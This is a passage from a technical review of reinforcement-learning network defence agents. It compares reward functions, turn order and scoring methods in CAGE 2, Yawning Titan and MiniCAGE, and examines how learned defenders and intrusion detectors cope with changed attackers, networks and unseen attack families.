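$$R = -0.1\,(H-1) - S - B - 10\,I$$

*H* and *S* are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access. *B* is 1 if the defender uses Restore, and *I* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from *H* because the attacker always keeps its foothold on one user machine. If the attacker holds two more user machines and one server, and the defender uses Restore, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

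Using Restore once therefore carries the same penalty as leaving a server under the attacker's control for one step, or a user machine for ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, restoring a user machine increases the total discounted reward only if the attacker would otherwise have kept it for at least 11 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalties it avoids never add up to more than the penalty for restoring.

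That calculation leaves out the attacker's next moves. The attacker reaches the servers through user machines, so evicting it early prevents much larger losses. A perfectly trained agent would account for this, because its Q-values include later losses. But the immediate penalties favour waiting, and deep Q-learning is slow to learn from delayed losses.

Bates and colleagues list other questionable cases of equal penalties. The penalty for losing the operational server is 1 point a step, the same as for an enterprise server, although the attacker is then one action away from the 10-point disruption. The penalty for losing an operational host is only 0.1, the same as for a user machine, although the host is much closer to the operational server.

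The PPO defenders trained against the B-line attacker behaved as these reward values would suggest. With the standard reward, they used Restore about 86 times in a 100-step episode, 57 of them on enterprise hosts and 16 on user machines. With a sparse reward that had no penalty for restoring, they used it 66 times, 63 of them on user machines. The penalty apparently did more to change where the agents restored than to discourage them from restoring.

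The size of the penalties also matters. Bates and colleagues (2023) trained PPO defenders with rescaled versions of the CAGE 2 penalties, using 15 training runs for each version. They scored all the defenders with the original reward over 100 steps.

| Penalties in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 1 and 10) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
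| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only 1 and 10 multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Dividing every penalty by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but the score against Meander became much worse. One explanation that fits the figures is that the agents in both low-scoring versions left the user machines undefended. In the second half of the episode, they lost about 0.36 points a step more than the original. The penalty for four occupied user machines, all except the foothold, would be 0.4 a step. In one version the penalty for a user machine may have been too small to learn from, and in the other it was much smaller than the rest.

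### Counting compromises within a step

Bates and colleagues compare reward functions by counting compromised machines rather than by the agents' average reward, because each function has its own scale. A defender that averages 80 under one function may protect the network worse than a defender that averages −500 under another.

The moment of counting matters. A simulator runs the attacker's and the defender's actions one after the other, and calculates the reward when both have finished. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender then restores one, the reward reflects only the two machines still compromised. The ground-truth score for step *t* uses the higher count:

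$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of compromised machines, counted once between the two actions and again at the end of the step. The example scores 3, and lower scores are better. The published figures are averages per step.

Some PPO defenders in Yawning Titan earned the maximum reward of 100 over 100 steps, even though their average ground-truth score was 0.9. The attacker compromised a machine on nine steps in ten, but the defender restored it before the reward was calculated. Even a brief compromise could be serious on a real network, because rebuilding a server does not recover stolen passwords.

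### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

Bates and colleagues compared five rewards in Yawning Titan and four of them in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with several bugs fixed.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
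| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Plain dense | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy | Standard CAGE 2 reward |

They trained 25 defenders from scratch for every combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The DQN defenders in Yawning Titan could scan, restore or place a decoy. Their results below are averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines and three turn orders.

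| Reward (DQN) | Ground-truth score | 95% interval | Worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.12 | 0.56–1.69 | 1.50 |
| Sparse positive | 1.48 | 1.03–1.93 | 2.38 |
| Plain dense | 3.80 | 2.81–4.78 | 4.22 |
| Complex dense | 5.44 | 4.27–6.62 | 5.91 |
| Sparse negative | 5.98 | 3.11–8.86 | 7.16 |

The last column shows conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 5% of results. It matters because a defender that is usually excellent may still be unacceptable if its worst results are disastrous. The two rewards with the best overall averages also did best on this measure.

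PPO defenders with the same actions showed a similar pattern. They averaged 2.00 with the sparse positive-negative reward, 2.69 with the sparse positive, 6.29 with the plain dense, 6.21 with the complex dense, and 10.29 with the sparse negative.

Much of the difference between rewards comes from the largest network.

| Reward (DQN) | 2 machines | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 2.68 |
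| Sparse positive | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.28 | 2.76 |
| Plain dense | 0.69 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 4.88 | 11.14 |
| Complex dense | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 3.86 | 20.63 |
| Sparse negative | 0.98 | 1.99 | 2.77 | 8.81 | 15.37 |

On two machines, the choice of reward hardly matters, though the dense rewards do slightly better. Without the 50-machine network, the complex dense reward would average about 1.6 instead of 5.44, and the sparse positive-negative reward about 0.7. The trend still favours sparse rewards, because real networks are larger than any of these. But each test network was a line of machines facing one scripted attacker, so we can infer little about an office network from the exact size of the advantage.

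Bates and colleagues also measured how reliably each reward trains an agent. One measure was how much the average reward fluctuates during a training run, after removing the general upward trend. For the DQN defenders, this fluctuation was five to eight times higher with the dense rewards than with the sparse positive and positive-negative ones. The difference may partly reflect scale, because dense rewards run into the hundreds or thousands per episode and the paper does not describe any rescaling for this measure. The sparse negative reward scored best on this measure even though it produced the worst defenders, because the average reward is very stable when an agent learns nothing.

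Another measure, the variation in final results between runs, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.46 across the five rewards, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them for DQN.

### Why a penalty for total loss stops teaching

The sparse negative reward did worst because its signal disappears as the defender improves. Suppose a DQN defender on the 50-machine network learns to keep at least one machine clean. It then receives 0 at every step, whether it loses 49 machines or none. Its training targets now contain only its own discounted estimates, so those estimates drift towards zero for every action and no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

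When decoys were available and the attacker moved first, PPO defenders trained with the sparse negative reward had an average episode reward of 0.0, the best possible, even though an average of 9.3 machines were compromised.

By contrast, the agent receives the sparse positive reward more often as it defends better. The 50-machine network has about a quadrillion combinations of clean and compromised machines, and only one earns the reward, so the reward is extremely sparse across the possible states. But every episode starts in that one state and a good defender stays there, so it may receive the reward at almost every step.

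Making a reward negative does not by itself make training worse. Bates and colleagues trained PPO defenders on a network of 10 machines with the sparse positive reward lowered by 1, so that a clean network gave 0 and anything else gave −1. These defenders did as well as those trained with the original reward, or slightly better, both when the attacker always moved first and when the defender did. A DQN might still learn more slowly, because its neural network would have to learn the large constant that this change subtracts from every Q-value, but the experiment did not include DQN.

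### Who moves first

In a simulator, either the attacker or the defender acts first in each step. If the attacker goes first, the defender can clean up before the reward is calculated. If the defender goes first, any machine the attacker compromises during the step is still compromised when the reward is calculated. The random order alternates between these two sequences, with the starting sequence chosen by chance in each episode, so the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond.

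| Reward (DQN) | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 2.12 | 1.42 |
| Plain dense | 1.31 | 0.77 | 9.30 |
| Complex dense | 1.27 | 6.81 | 8.24 |
| Sparse negative | 5.82 | 2.68 | 9.44 |

The best possible score is 0.90 when the attacker moves first, because it attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. Both leading sparse rewards reached that score. Their advantage is largest when the order is random, which is the most realistic of the three orders because a real attacker doesn't take turns.

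When the defender moves first, the plain dense reward has the lowest average. This column is an exception to Bates and colleagues' claim that sparse rewards gave the best DQN defenders throughout Yawning Titan. The plain dense reward's average is quite uncertain, however, with a 95% interval that extends up to 2.03. The complex dense reward did far worse in the same column, although it only adds small penalties for actions. Those penalties made little difference in the other two columns, so their effect probably depends on the game's details and on chance.

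An earlier paper, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), tested three of the rewards with PPO and explains how turn order can deprive an agent of reward. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, it could not stop the next attack, so the network was clean at the end of a step only if the attacker did nothing. The defender could therefore earn the sparse positive reward on at most about one step in ten. Defenders trained with that reward averaged 3.91 compromised machines on 10-machine networks, compared with 1.76 for the plain dense reward. On 50-machine networks, the averages were 12.68 and 8.30. Once the defenders could place decoys, they could keep the network clean, and the sparse positive reward gave a perfect score of 0 on every network of up to 20 machines.

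The 2026 paper repeats the 2025 figures unchanged, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. They do support the condition that the agent must be able to reach the rewarded state by its own actions, and must do so often. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to avoid turn-based simulation where possible, and otherwise to test how much a trained defender depends on the order of turns.

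### A narrower result in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE keeps CAGE 2's more office-like network, and B-line was the only attacker in these experiments. The DQN defenders trained for 2.5 million steps. The differences were much smaller than in Yawning Titan.

| Reward (DQN) | Ground-truth score | 95% interval | Worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.48 | 1.42–1.55 | 2.97 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.51 | 1.45–1.58 | 2.85 |
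| Standard CAGE 2 | 1.57 | 1.52–1.63 | 2.32 |
| Sparse negative | 2.75 | 2.67–2.84 | 3.65 |

The sparse positive reward does better than the standard one by 0.09 machines, but their intervals overlap. In the worst cases, it does worse by 0.65 machines, so an organisation that cares mainly about avoiding disasters might reasonably choose the standard reward.

Bates and colleagues also recorded what the PPO defenders in MiniCAGE allowed the attacker to do. The figures are averages per 100-step episode, and "taken over" means the attacker gained full control.

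| Reward (PPO) | Operational server disrupted | Operational server taken over | Enterprise hosts taken over | User machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 20.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.56 | 3.94 | 2.72 | 22.16 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 0.03 | 8.12 | 21.80 | 4.20 |
| Sparse negative | 4.93 | 11.55 | 2.25 | 1.07 |

The sparse positive defenders mostly confined the attacker to user machines, but they let it disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as the standard defenders did. The ground-truth score does not reflect this difference because it replaces the CAGE 2 reward's machine weights with equal weights, so a receptionist's computer counts as much as the server that runs the factory.

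Which defender is better depends on how much the server matters. The PPO defenders averaged 1.29 compromised machines per step with the sparse positive reward and 1.41 with the standard one, a difference of 12 machine-steps over an episode. But the sparse reward also led to 0.25 more disruptions per episode. It is therefore the better choice only if one disruption does less harm than about 48 steps of an ordinary compromise. For a factory, that seems unlikely if the compromised machines are office computers, but it could be true if they are important servers.

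The standard defenders also lost control of the operational server eight times per episode, though they nearly always recovered it before the attacker's next action. Bates and colleagues suggest that the best way to protect the server in the simulation may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck near its target. They call this strategy untenable on a real network. B-line gives the defender time to react, but an attacker that disrupted the server as soon as it gained control might succeed in many of those eight cases.

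Unlike the sparse positive reward, the sparse positive-negative reward penalised disruption, but the penalty did not help. Defenders trained with it suffered 2.56 disruptions per episode. The paper does not explain this result. A few bad training runs among the 25 could account for it, and the penalty of 1 is also small compared with the 100 points available for keeping the network clean.

The sparse positive defenders also restored fewer machines than the standard ones in MiniCAGE, but in Yawning Titan this depended on the turn order. When the attacker moved first, PPO defenders with either of the leading sparse rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps, compared with 81 for the complex dense reward, which penalised restoring. In the other two orders, they restored less often than the dense defenders but placed decoys on nearly all the remaining steps. With the defender first, the sparse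 positive defenders restored less than once per episode and placed 99 decoys, while the complex dense defenders restored 41 times and placed 58. A company would probably switch off a defender that restored a machine at every step. A sparse reward therefore needs some limit on disruption, set through the reward, the available actions or priorities that operators can adjust after training.

The dense defenders may also have been weak. The PPO defenders trained on the CAGE 2 reward averaged −0.99 a step on that same reward, or about −99 per episode. Bates and colleagues (2023) trained a PPO defender that scored −16 against the same attacker over the same number of steps. They based it on the winning competition entry, with tuned settings and a fixed rule for choosing decoys. The two simulators differ slightly, but *CybORG++* reports that their scores matched closely in tests with six pairs of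 attackers and defenders.

A defender that scores −16 can use Restore at most 16 times, not 86, so the standard reward can train a defender to use Restore much less often than the 2026 comparison suggests. The 2026 study used mostly default settings for every reward, which is fair, but it shows only that sparse rewards work better without tuning. Nobody seems to have published a ground-truth score for a well-tuned CAGE 2 defender. Until someone does, the MiniCAGE result is weak evidence that sparse rewards would still be better after tuning.

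### The reward that a live network cannot pay

The leading sparse rewards depend on two conditions that hold in simulators but not in real networks. One is that every episode starts with a clean network. Bates and colleagues say this is part of why sparse rewards work in cyber defence, and they don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

The clean start matters because a defender that starts with a compromised network can take far longer to earn a reward. Suppose the attacker in Yawning Titan holds all 10 machines when the episode begins. The defender has no decoys and restores one machine per step, and the attacker takes one back on nine steps in ten. The defender gains a net one machine every ten steps on average, so it needs about 100 steps, a whole episode, to earn its first reward, even if it never makes a mistake. An untrained DQN acting at random would almost never earn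 it. A defender installed on a real network may well start with machines already compromised, since Mandiant found that intruders typically go unnoticed for two weeks.

The other condition is that the simulator tracks which machines are compromised. It needs this information to calculate the reward, and Yawning Titan also includes it in the agent's observations. That probably explains why the best PPO defenders there almost never used their scan action. Hicks and colleagues call such inputs "magic" observations because no real monitoring system could supply them.

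A designer can still use the sparse reward to train in a simulator and then deploy the finished policy, which needs no reward to choose its actions. The sparse reward is harder to use if the agent must keep learning after deployment. To give a reward of +1 for a clean network, someone would have to verify at every step that no machine is compromised, and a defender who could do that would have little need for a learned policy to find the attacker.

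The obvious substitute is to give the agent +1 at every step when the anomaly detector raises no alarm anywhere. But if the detector misses an intruder, as it usually did with the Beurk rootkit on the Raspberry Pi, this rewards the agent at every step for leaving the intruder alone.

False alarms have the opposite effect and withhold the reward when the network is clean. Suppose each machine has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step. A clean network of 13 machines then has no alarms on 88% of steps, which may be enough to learn from. With 1,000 machines, that falls to about one step in 23,000, so the agent would almost never be rewarded, however well it defended. For the large network to have no alarms on nine steps in ten, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 per machine at each step.

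A reward that deducts a little for each alarm is less sensitive to noise. On the same 1,000 clean machines, it would deduct for about 10 false alarms per step, usually give or take 3, so an attack that set off 20 more would stand out. But this reward is again dense and anomaly-based, so it creates the same incentives to silence the detector or block legitimate traffic. Potential-based shaping would remove some of those incentives, but Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether designers can construct a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network.

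## How much does a learned defence lose when the attack changes?

The reward experiments in Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE tested defenders against the same scripted attacker they had trained against. A defender on a real network won't have that advantage. An attack can change in several ways, and each requires something different from the defence.

| What changes | Example | What the defence must handle |
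|---|---|---|
| Attacker's strategy | An intruder returns to machines it has lost | Familiar actions in an unfamiliar order |
| Network | Two servers exchange roles | Familiar attacks, with alerts in unfamiliar places |
| Variant of a known attack | A flood uses different packet sizes | Measurements close to those in training |
| Attack family | A port scan reaches a detector trained on floods and password guessing | Measurements that may resemble no attack in training |

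Most of the evidence on agents that choose responses comes from PPO. In the closest DQN result, from Dutta and colleagues, the defender stopped between 84% and 95% of attacks that followed new paths, but every technique in those paths had appeared in training.

### An attacker that comes back

Two early studies found that learned defenders did well against attackers with a fixed strategy but worse against an attacker that also used reinforcement learning. In 2022, partly inspired by those results, Wolk and colleagues tried a simpler change. They tested six PPO-based defenders trained for CAGE 2 against RandomMeander, a scripted attacker the defenders had not trained against. RandomMeander is Meander, the attacker that works through the network subnet by subnet, with one rule removed. Meander doesn't exploit the same machine twice, even after the defender has removed it from that machine,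 unless its latest exploit failed. RandomMeander picks any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls but can also retake those it has lost.

The "Tuned PPO" defender is a single model whose settings came from an automated search. The ensemble takes a vote among seven models, and the multi-ensemble takes a vote among five ensembles. The two transfer-learning agents trained on a series of different attackers and game lengths. The hierarchical agent first chooses a kind of action and then a machine to use it on. The table shows average scores over 100 steps, where 0 is perfect.

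| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 | 18% smaller |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 | 24% smaller |
| Uses only Restore | −192.62 | −175.22 | 9% smaller |
| Hierarchical PPO | −57.89 | −42.08 | 27% smaller |
| Transfer learning with action embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 | 11% larger |
| Ensemble | −19.81 | −26.34 | 33% larger |
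| Transfer learning | −18.24 | −24.68 | 35% larger |
| Multi-ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 | 38% larger |
| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 | 65% larger |

The simple defenders did better against RandomMeander because it is a less efficient attacker, yet five of the six learned defenders did worse. Meander's rule may explain the drop. Once a defender has evicted Meander from a machine, that machine is usually safe for the rest of the game, so a policy can learn to stop guarding it, but RandomMeander can attack the machine again.

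The hierarchical agent improved, and Wolk and colleagues suggest this is because it was less closely fitted to the details of each attacker. It was also by far the weakest learned defender against Meander, so its performance had less room to fall, and it was still the weakest against RandomMeander.

The damage was smaller than the percentages suggest. Tuned PPO lost about 15 points but still finished 138 points ahead of the defender that only restores. It is more worrying that most of the learned defenders did worse after a small change that made the attacker weaker overall. Wolk and colleagues point out that an untested attack strategy may be even more effective.

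Nyberg and Johnson tested the same kind of change more systematically in 2023. In their simulation, an attacker works through a graph of attack steps to capture valuable targets, or flags. The defender can switch on defences that block particular steps, but is penalised for each one at every later step. The attacker may move at random, complete every step at one depth before going deeper (breadth-first), follow one branch to its end (depth-first), or use knowledge of the whole graph to take the shortest route to each flag (pathfinder). Nyberg and Johnson trained a PPO policy against each of these attackers and another against a mixture, then tested every policy against all of them.

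The policies kept some of their ability against unfamiliar attackers, but how much depended on which attacker they had trained against. The policy trained against the breadth-first attacker earned the highest reward against its own opponent but did significantly worse than the other policies against the remaining attackers. The policy trained against the depth-first attacker earned the lowest reward against its own opponent but did much better, on average, against the others. The breadth-first attacker is probably slow to reach anything valuable, so training against it does little to reward a fast defence. If so, a policy may score highly in training only because its opponent was easy.

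Nyberg and Johnson also note that a "tripwire" works the same way whatever the attacker's strategy. It is a fixed rule that switches on a defence when an alert reports the attack step that defence blocks. They did not run the tripwire in this experiment, so PPO's advantage over it against unfamiliar attackers is unknown. In a separate experiment with various rates of false and missed alerts, PPO averaged −50 and the tripwire −73, but each PPO policy was tested at the error rates it had trained on. The tripwire did better on graphs of more than 20 attack steps.

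### The same attack on a changed network

Wolk and colleagues also kept the same attackers and changed the network. In one test, they swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers. In another, they gave the attacker extra routes from the user machines to the enterprise servers. The table shows how much each defender's total penalty changed across games of 30, 50 and 100 steps against B-line and Meander. The first column repeats the RandomMeander results for comparison.

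| Defender | New attacker | Two servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-ensemble | +38% | +202% | +25% |
| Ensemble | +33% | +213% | +26% |
| Transfer learning | +35% | +89% | +25% |
| Transfer learning with action embedding | +11% | +139% | +43% |
| Tuned PPO | +65% | +126% | +1% |
| Hierarchical PPO | −27% | +113% | −2% |

An increase of about 200% means the penalty roughly tripled. The score of the multi-ensemble, which came second in the competition, fell from −57 to −172. That is still far better than the restore-only defender's −824. The restore-only defender's score changed by only a few per cent because it just reacts to the latest alert.

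The swap did so much damage because each of the 52 bits in the observation always describes the same machine. A policy can therefore learn to respond to a particular bit with a particular decoy. Which decoys work depends on the operating system, so after the swap the learned decoy may no longer work on that server, even though the network's layout and the attacker's methods have not changed.

A defender's result on one change is a poor guide to its result on another. Tuned PPO's performance fell most against the new attacker, but the extra routes barely affected it. The hierarchical agent did better against the new attacker, yet swapping the servers more than doubled its penalty. When Wolk and colleagues swapped four user machines instead of two servers, tuned PPO's penalty grew by only 30%.

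Wolk and colleagues think unknown routes are more likely in practice than wrongly identified servers, because defenders usually know what their own machines are. If they are right, the milder losses in the last column are more realistic. But organisations also replace and rebuild servers, and a policy trained before such a change would then face something like the swap.

This weakness comes from the designer's choice to describe the network to the agent as a machine-by-machine list, so a DQN given the same list would probably share it. Applebaum and colleagues had already found that tabular Q-learning generalised poorly from such lists.

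Direct evidence on deep Q-learning comes from agents that attack networks. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the agents had to break into a simulated office network, find a server holding valuable data and send the data out. The researchers trained each agent on five versions of the network that differed only in their numerical addresses, then tested it on a sixth. Because attackers and defenders have different goals, the results bear only on how well a learned policy transfers.

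One agent, which used Double DQN, won every game on the five training networks and none on the sixth, which had different addresses. The agent's input was a list of numbers that a language model produced from a text description of the network, including its addresses. Ondřej and colleagues plotted these lists for identical networks with four different address ranges, and the lists formed four separate clusters, so renumbering a network changed the agent's input even when nothing else about the network changed.

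A second agent, an ordinary DQN, is harder to interpret, though it looks like an even stronger example. It won 25.2% of games when trained and tested on one network, and 2.07% when trained on five and tested on the sixth. An agent that picked valid actions at random won 6%. The DQN's inputs were 12 numbers, such as how many services a machine was running and whether the agent already controlled it, and included no addresses. If only the addresses changed, those inputs should have followed the same pattern as before. The two results also come from separately trained agents, so training on five networks may itself have produced a worse policy. The study therefore doesn't establish that the new addresses caused the DQN's poor performance on the new network.

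Other agents avoided the Double DQN's collapse. A tabular Q-learning agent that replaced addresses with descriptions such as "host with port 22 open" won 65.5% of games on the sixth network, and an agent based on a large language model won 95%.

### Altered attacks and unseen families

Most research on new attacks concerns detectors, which classify traffic but don't choose a response. This research is relevant here because a detector often supplies the agent's observations, trigger or reward.

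Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, most clearly compares altered attacks with unseen attack families. Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and withheld some real attack families only to check that the substitute was realistic. Zaro found that it was not, and made the mismatch the subject of the paper.

The study trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of labelled network traffic. Two combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost), and two are neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of normal traffic.

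To create variants, Zaro adjusted 42 measurements that an attacker can influence, such as packet sizes and timing, searching for the changes most likely to fool the detector. The adjustments could at most roughly double a typical measurement. To test new families, Zaro removed one family at a time from training, retrained every detector and measured how much of the missing family each one detected. The figures are percentages of attack traffic detected, averaged over five runs.

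| Detector | Known attacks | Altered known attacks (worst case) | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 22.8 |

The random forest and XGBoost tied on altered attacks, but the random forest detected nearly twice as much of the unseen attack families. The transformer beat the convolutional network on altered attacks but did slightly worse on unseen families.

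An altered attack stays close to its original, so a detector can catch it if its boundary leaves some room around the attacks it was trained on. A new family of attacks may lie far from these, where the training data gave the detector no basis for drawing a boundary. The altered floods in the DeepEdgeIDS study were variants close to their originals, so success on them is little evidence that a detector would catch other kinds of attack.

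The averages hide large differences between families. The last column shows results for an autoencoder that Zaro trained only on normal traffic, so every family was new to it.

| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
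| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 4.5 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Every trained classifier caught the distributed floods when they were left out of training, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which look similar. But when the ordinary attacks were left out and the distributed floods kept, both neural networks missed about 96% of the ordinary attacks.

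The results also depend heavily on chance. The transformer caught 88.2% of the unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The botnet and web-attack rows are especially unreliable because they use only 221 and 32 test records per run, but leaving them out barely changes the gap for three of the four detectors.

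The autoencoder's results are the most troubling for rewards based on anomaly scores. It caught 4.6% of attacks on average, and flagged distributed floods less often than it flagged normal traffic. A randomly chosen attack record did score higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 90% of the time. But to be flagged, an attack had to score higher than 99% of normal traffic, which includes many unusual but harmless records.

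On the network in the earlier example, where 1,000 of a million daily flows are malicious, this detector would raise 46 genuine alarms and 9,990 false ones a day. Blocking every flagged flow would then do more good than harm only if a missed attack did more than about 217 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate flow, compared with 10.2 times for the detector in that example. A label-free reward built on this detector would have the same errors. A detector that measures the traffic of a whole gateway, as DeepEdgeIDS does, should detect floods much more easily than one that scores each connection separately.

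Some detectors did better on other datasets. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Zaro's random forest caught 83.3% of unseen families and XGBoost 71.0%, but the convolutional network caught only 28.5%. In a University of New Brunswick thesis, Aisida (2024) withheld each of nine attack types in a third dataset, UNSW-NB15, and found that a random forest detected seven of them completely. According to Zaro, *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) found that detectors caught most unseen classes but failed on those whose measurements differed most from the training attacks. How much a detector loses therefore depends heavily on what else the training data contains.

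### DQN detectors and withheld attacks

None of Zaro's detectors used reinforcement learning. A DQN detector that receives a reward for each correct label does much the same job as an ordinary classifier, so it has no obvious advantage on new attack families. The few studies that test this report excellent results, but their tests are weaker than they appear.

*DQN-IDS* (Tiwari, Bastian and Kul, February 2026) trained a convolutional network on 10 of the 15 traffic classes in CIC-IDS2017 and withheld the other five. The network's average confidence in its top answer was 99% on familiar traffic and 67% on withheld traffic. A DQN then used three measures of the network's confidence to decide whether each record was known or unknown. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.8%.

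The withheld attacks were new to the convolutional network, but the DQN had seen them during tuning. Tiwari and colleagues tuned it on 1,250 unlabelled records, half of them from the unknown classes. They took the 5% of records with the lowest confidence as examples of unknown traffic, which works well when half the records are unknown. On a network where one record in 1,000 is new, a sample of 1,250 would contain about one new record. The 62 records with the lowest confidence would then be mostly familiar traffic that is hard to classify, and the DQN would learn to label such traffic as unknown.

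It is also unclear what the DQN adds. The agent gets a positive reward when it picks whichever of two average profiles, known or unknown, is more similar to the current record, and a negative reward otherwise. A one-line rule that picks the more similar profile would earn the highest reward at every step.

In *Stability-Aware Evaluation of a CNN–LSTM–DQN Intrusion Detection System*, Rushendra, Ramli and Purnamasari (2026) left one attack at a time out of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and report that their DQN detector caught about 91% of the withheld attacks. Its recall in their main evaluation was 91.4%, so withholding an attack apparently made almost no difference. The detector raised about 1,031 alerts per million flows, compared with up to 44,845 for ordinary supervised models, which caught up to 98.4% of attacks. Most of the DQN's performance depended on prioritised replay, as a basic version without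 it caught only 42.5% of attacks.

That is far better than the 28.5% that Zaro's convolutional network achieved on the same dataset, but the designs differ too much to identify the reason. Leaving out a single attack may be an easier test than leaving out a family, because close relatives of the attack may stay in the training data. In Zaro's results, a single such relative raised detection of the distributed floods to 100%.

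### A detector on another network's traffic

Testing a detector on a second dataset changes the attacks, the machines, the ordinary users and often the measuring software at once, so the losses are large. *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (2021) found that average accuracy fell from 90.5% on the training dataset to 53.3% on others. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews later work, including one study in which near-perfect accuracy fell to chance level and another, on industrial devices, in which the average F1 score across classes dropped by up to 30 points.

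Such tests can overstate the problem, because two datasets seldom record the same measurements. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained detectors on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on TON_IoT, and vice versa. The datasets shared only seven measurements, so the detectors had fewer inputs than in the single-dataset tests. The random forest, which had performed best within each dataset, did much worse in both directions.

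Some of what a detector learns does transfer to new attacks. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), most detectors did worse on attacks from other networks. But one trained on distributed floods still worked very well against denial-of-service attacks recorded elsewhere, even though the attackers had used different methods.

These losses show that high accuracy on known attacks can be a poor guide to performance on new ones. Luna and colleagues reached 99.68% with a duelling DQN trained and tested on one dataset, and warn that simulated traffic can contain repeated features that let a detector identify an attack for the wrong reasons. A detector that learns those features can still score well when tested on the same dataset. Zaro's detectors also scored close to 100% on known attacks, and those scores did not indicate which would catch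 76% of unseen families and which 23%.

Results labelled "cross-dataset generalization" may not involve moving a trained detector between datasets. *From Detection to Response* (2026) uses the phrase as a heading for separate scores of 99.84% on one dataset and 95.30% on another, with the treatment of rare classes adjusted for each. These scores show that the design can be retrained for a second network, which is useful but a much less demanding test than moving a trained detector to it.

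Only one study seems to have moved a DQN between datasets. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (Hossain, Turja and colleagues, 2026) combined two collections of traffic from small connected devices and trained a DQN and a PPO agent on unusual records from them. In the results table, the DQN has 98.8% accuracy on unseen data and a 93.1% zero-day detection rate, slightly below PPO's 99.07% and 93.94%. Elsewhere, the paper puts the DQN's accuracy on unseen data 7.57% lower, which is inconsistent with the table.

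The zero-day figures have a more basic flaw. Hossain and colleagues measured how far each record lay from records in the other dataset and labelled everything at or above the 80th percentile as zero-day. This labels about a fifth of the records used to set the cut-off as zero-day attacks, whether or not any of them is new. When they checked how well the distance separated the two classes in their data, it scored 0.505, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They blame the large imbalance between attack and normal records, but that score doesn't depend on the balance. The 93.1% therefore shows that the DQN learned to reproduce an arbitrary cut-off, and doesn't show how it would handle a new attack.

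### What papers mean by "zero-day"

Security analysts use "zero-day attack" to mean an attack that exploits a flaw with no fix yet. Researchers who build detectors rarely have recordings of such attacks, so they use the term for something they can test.

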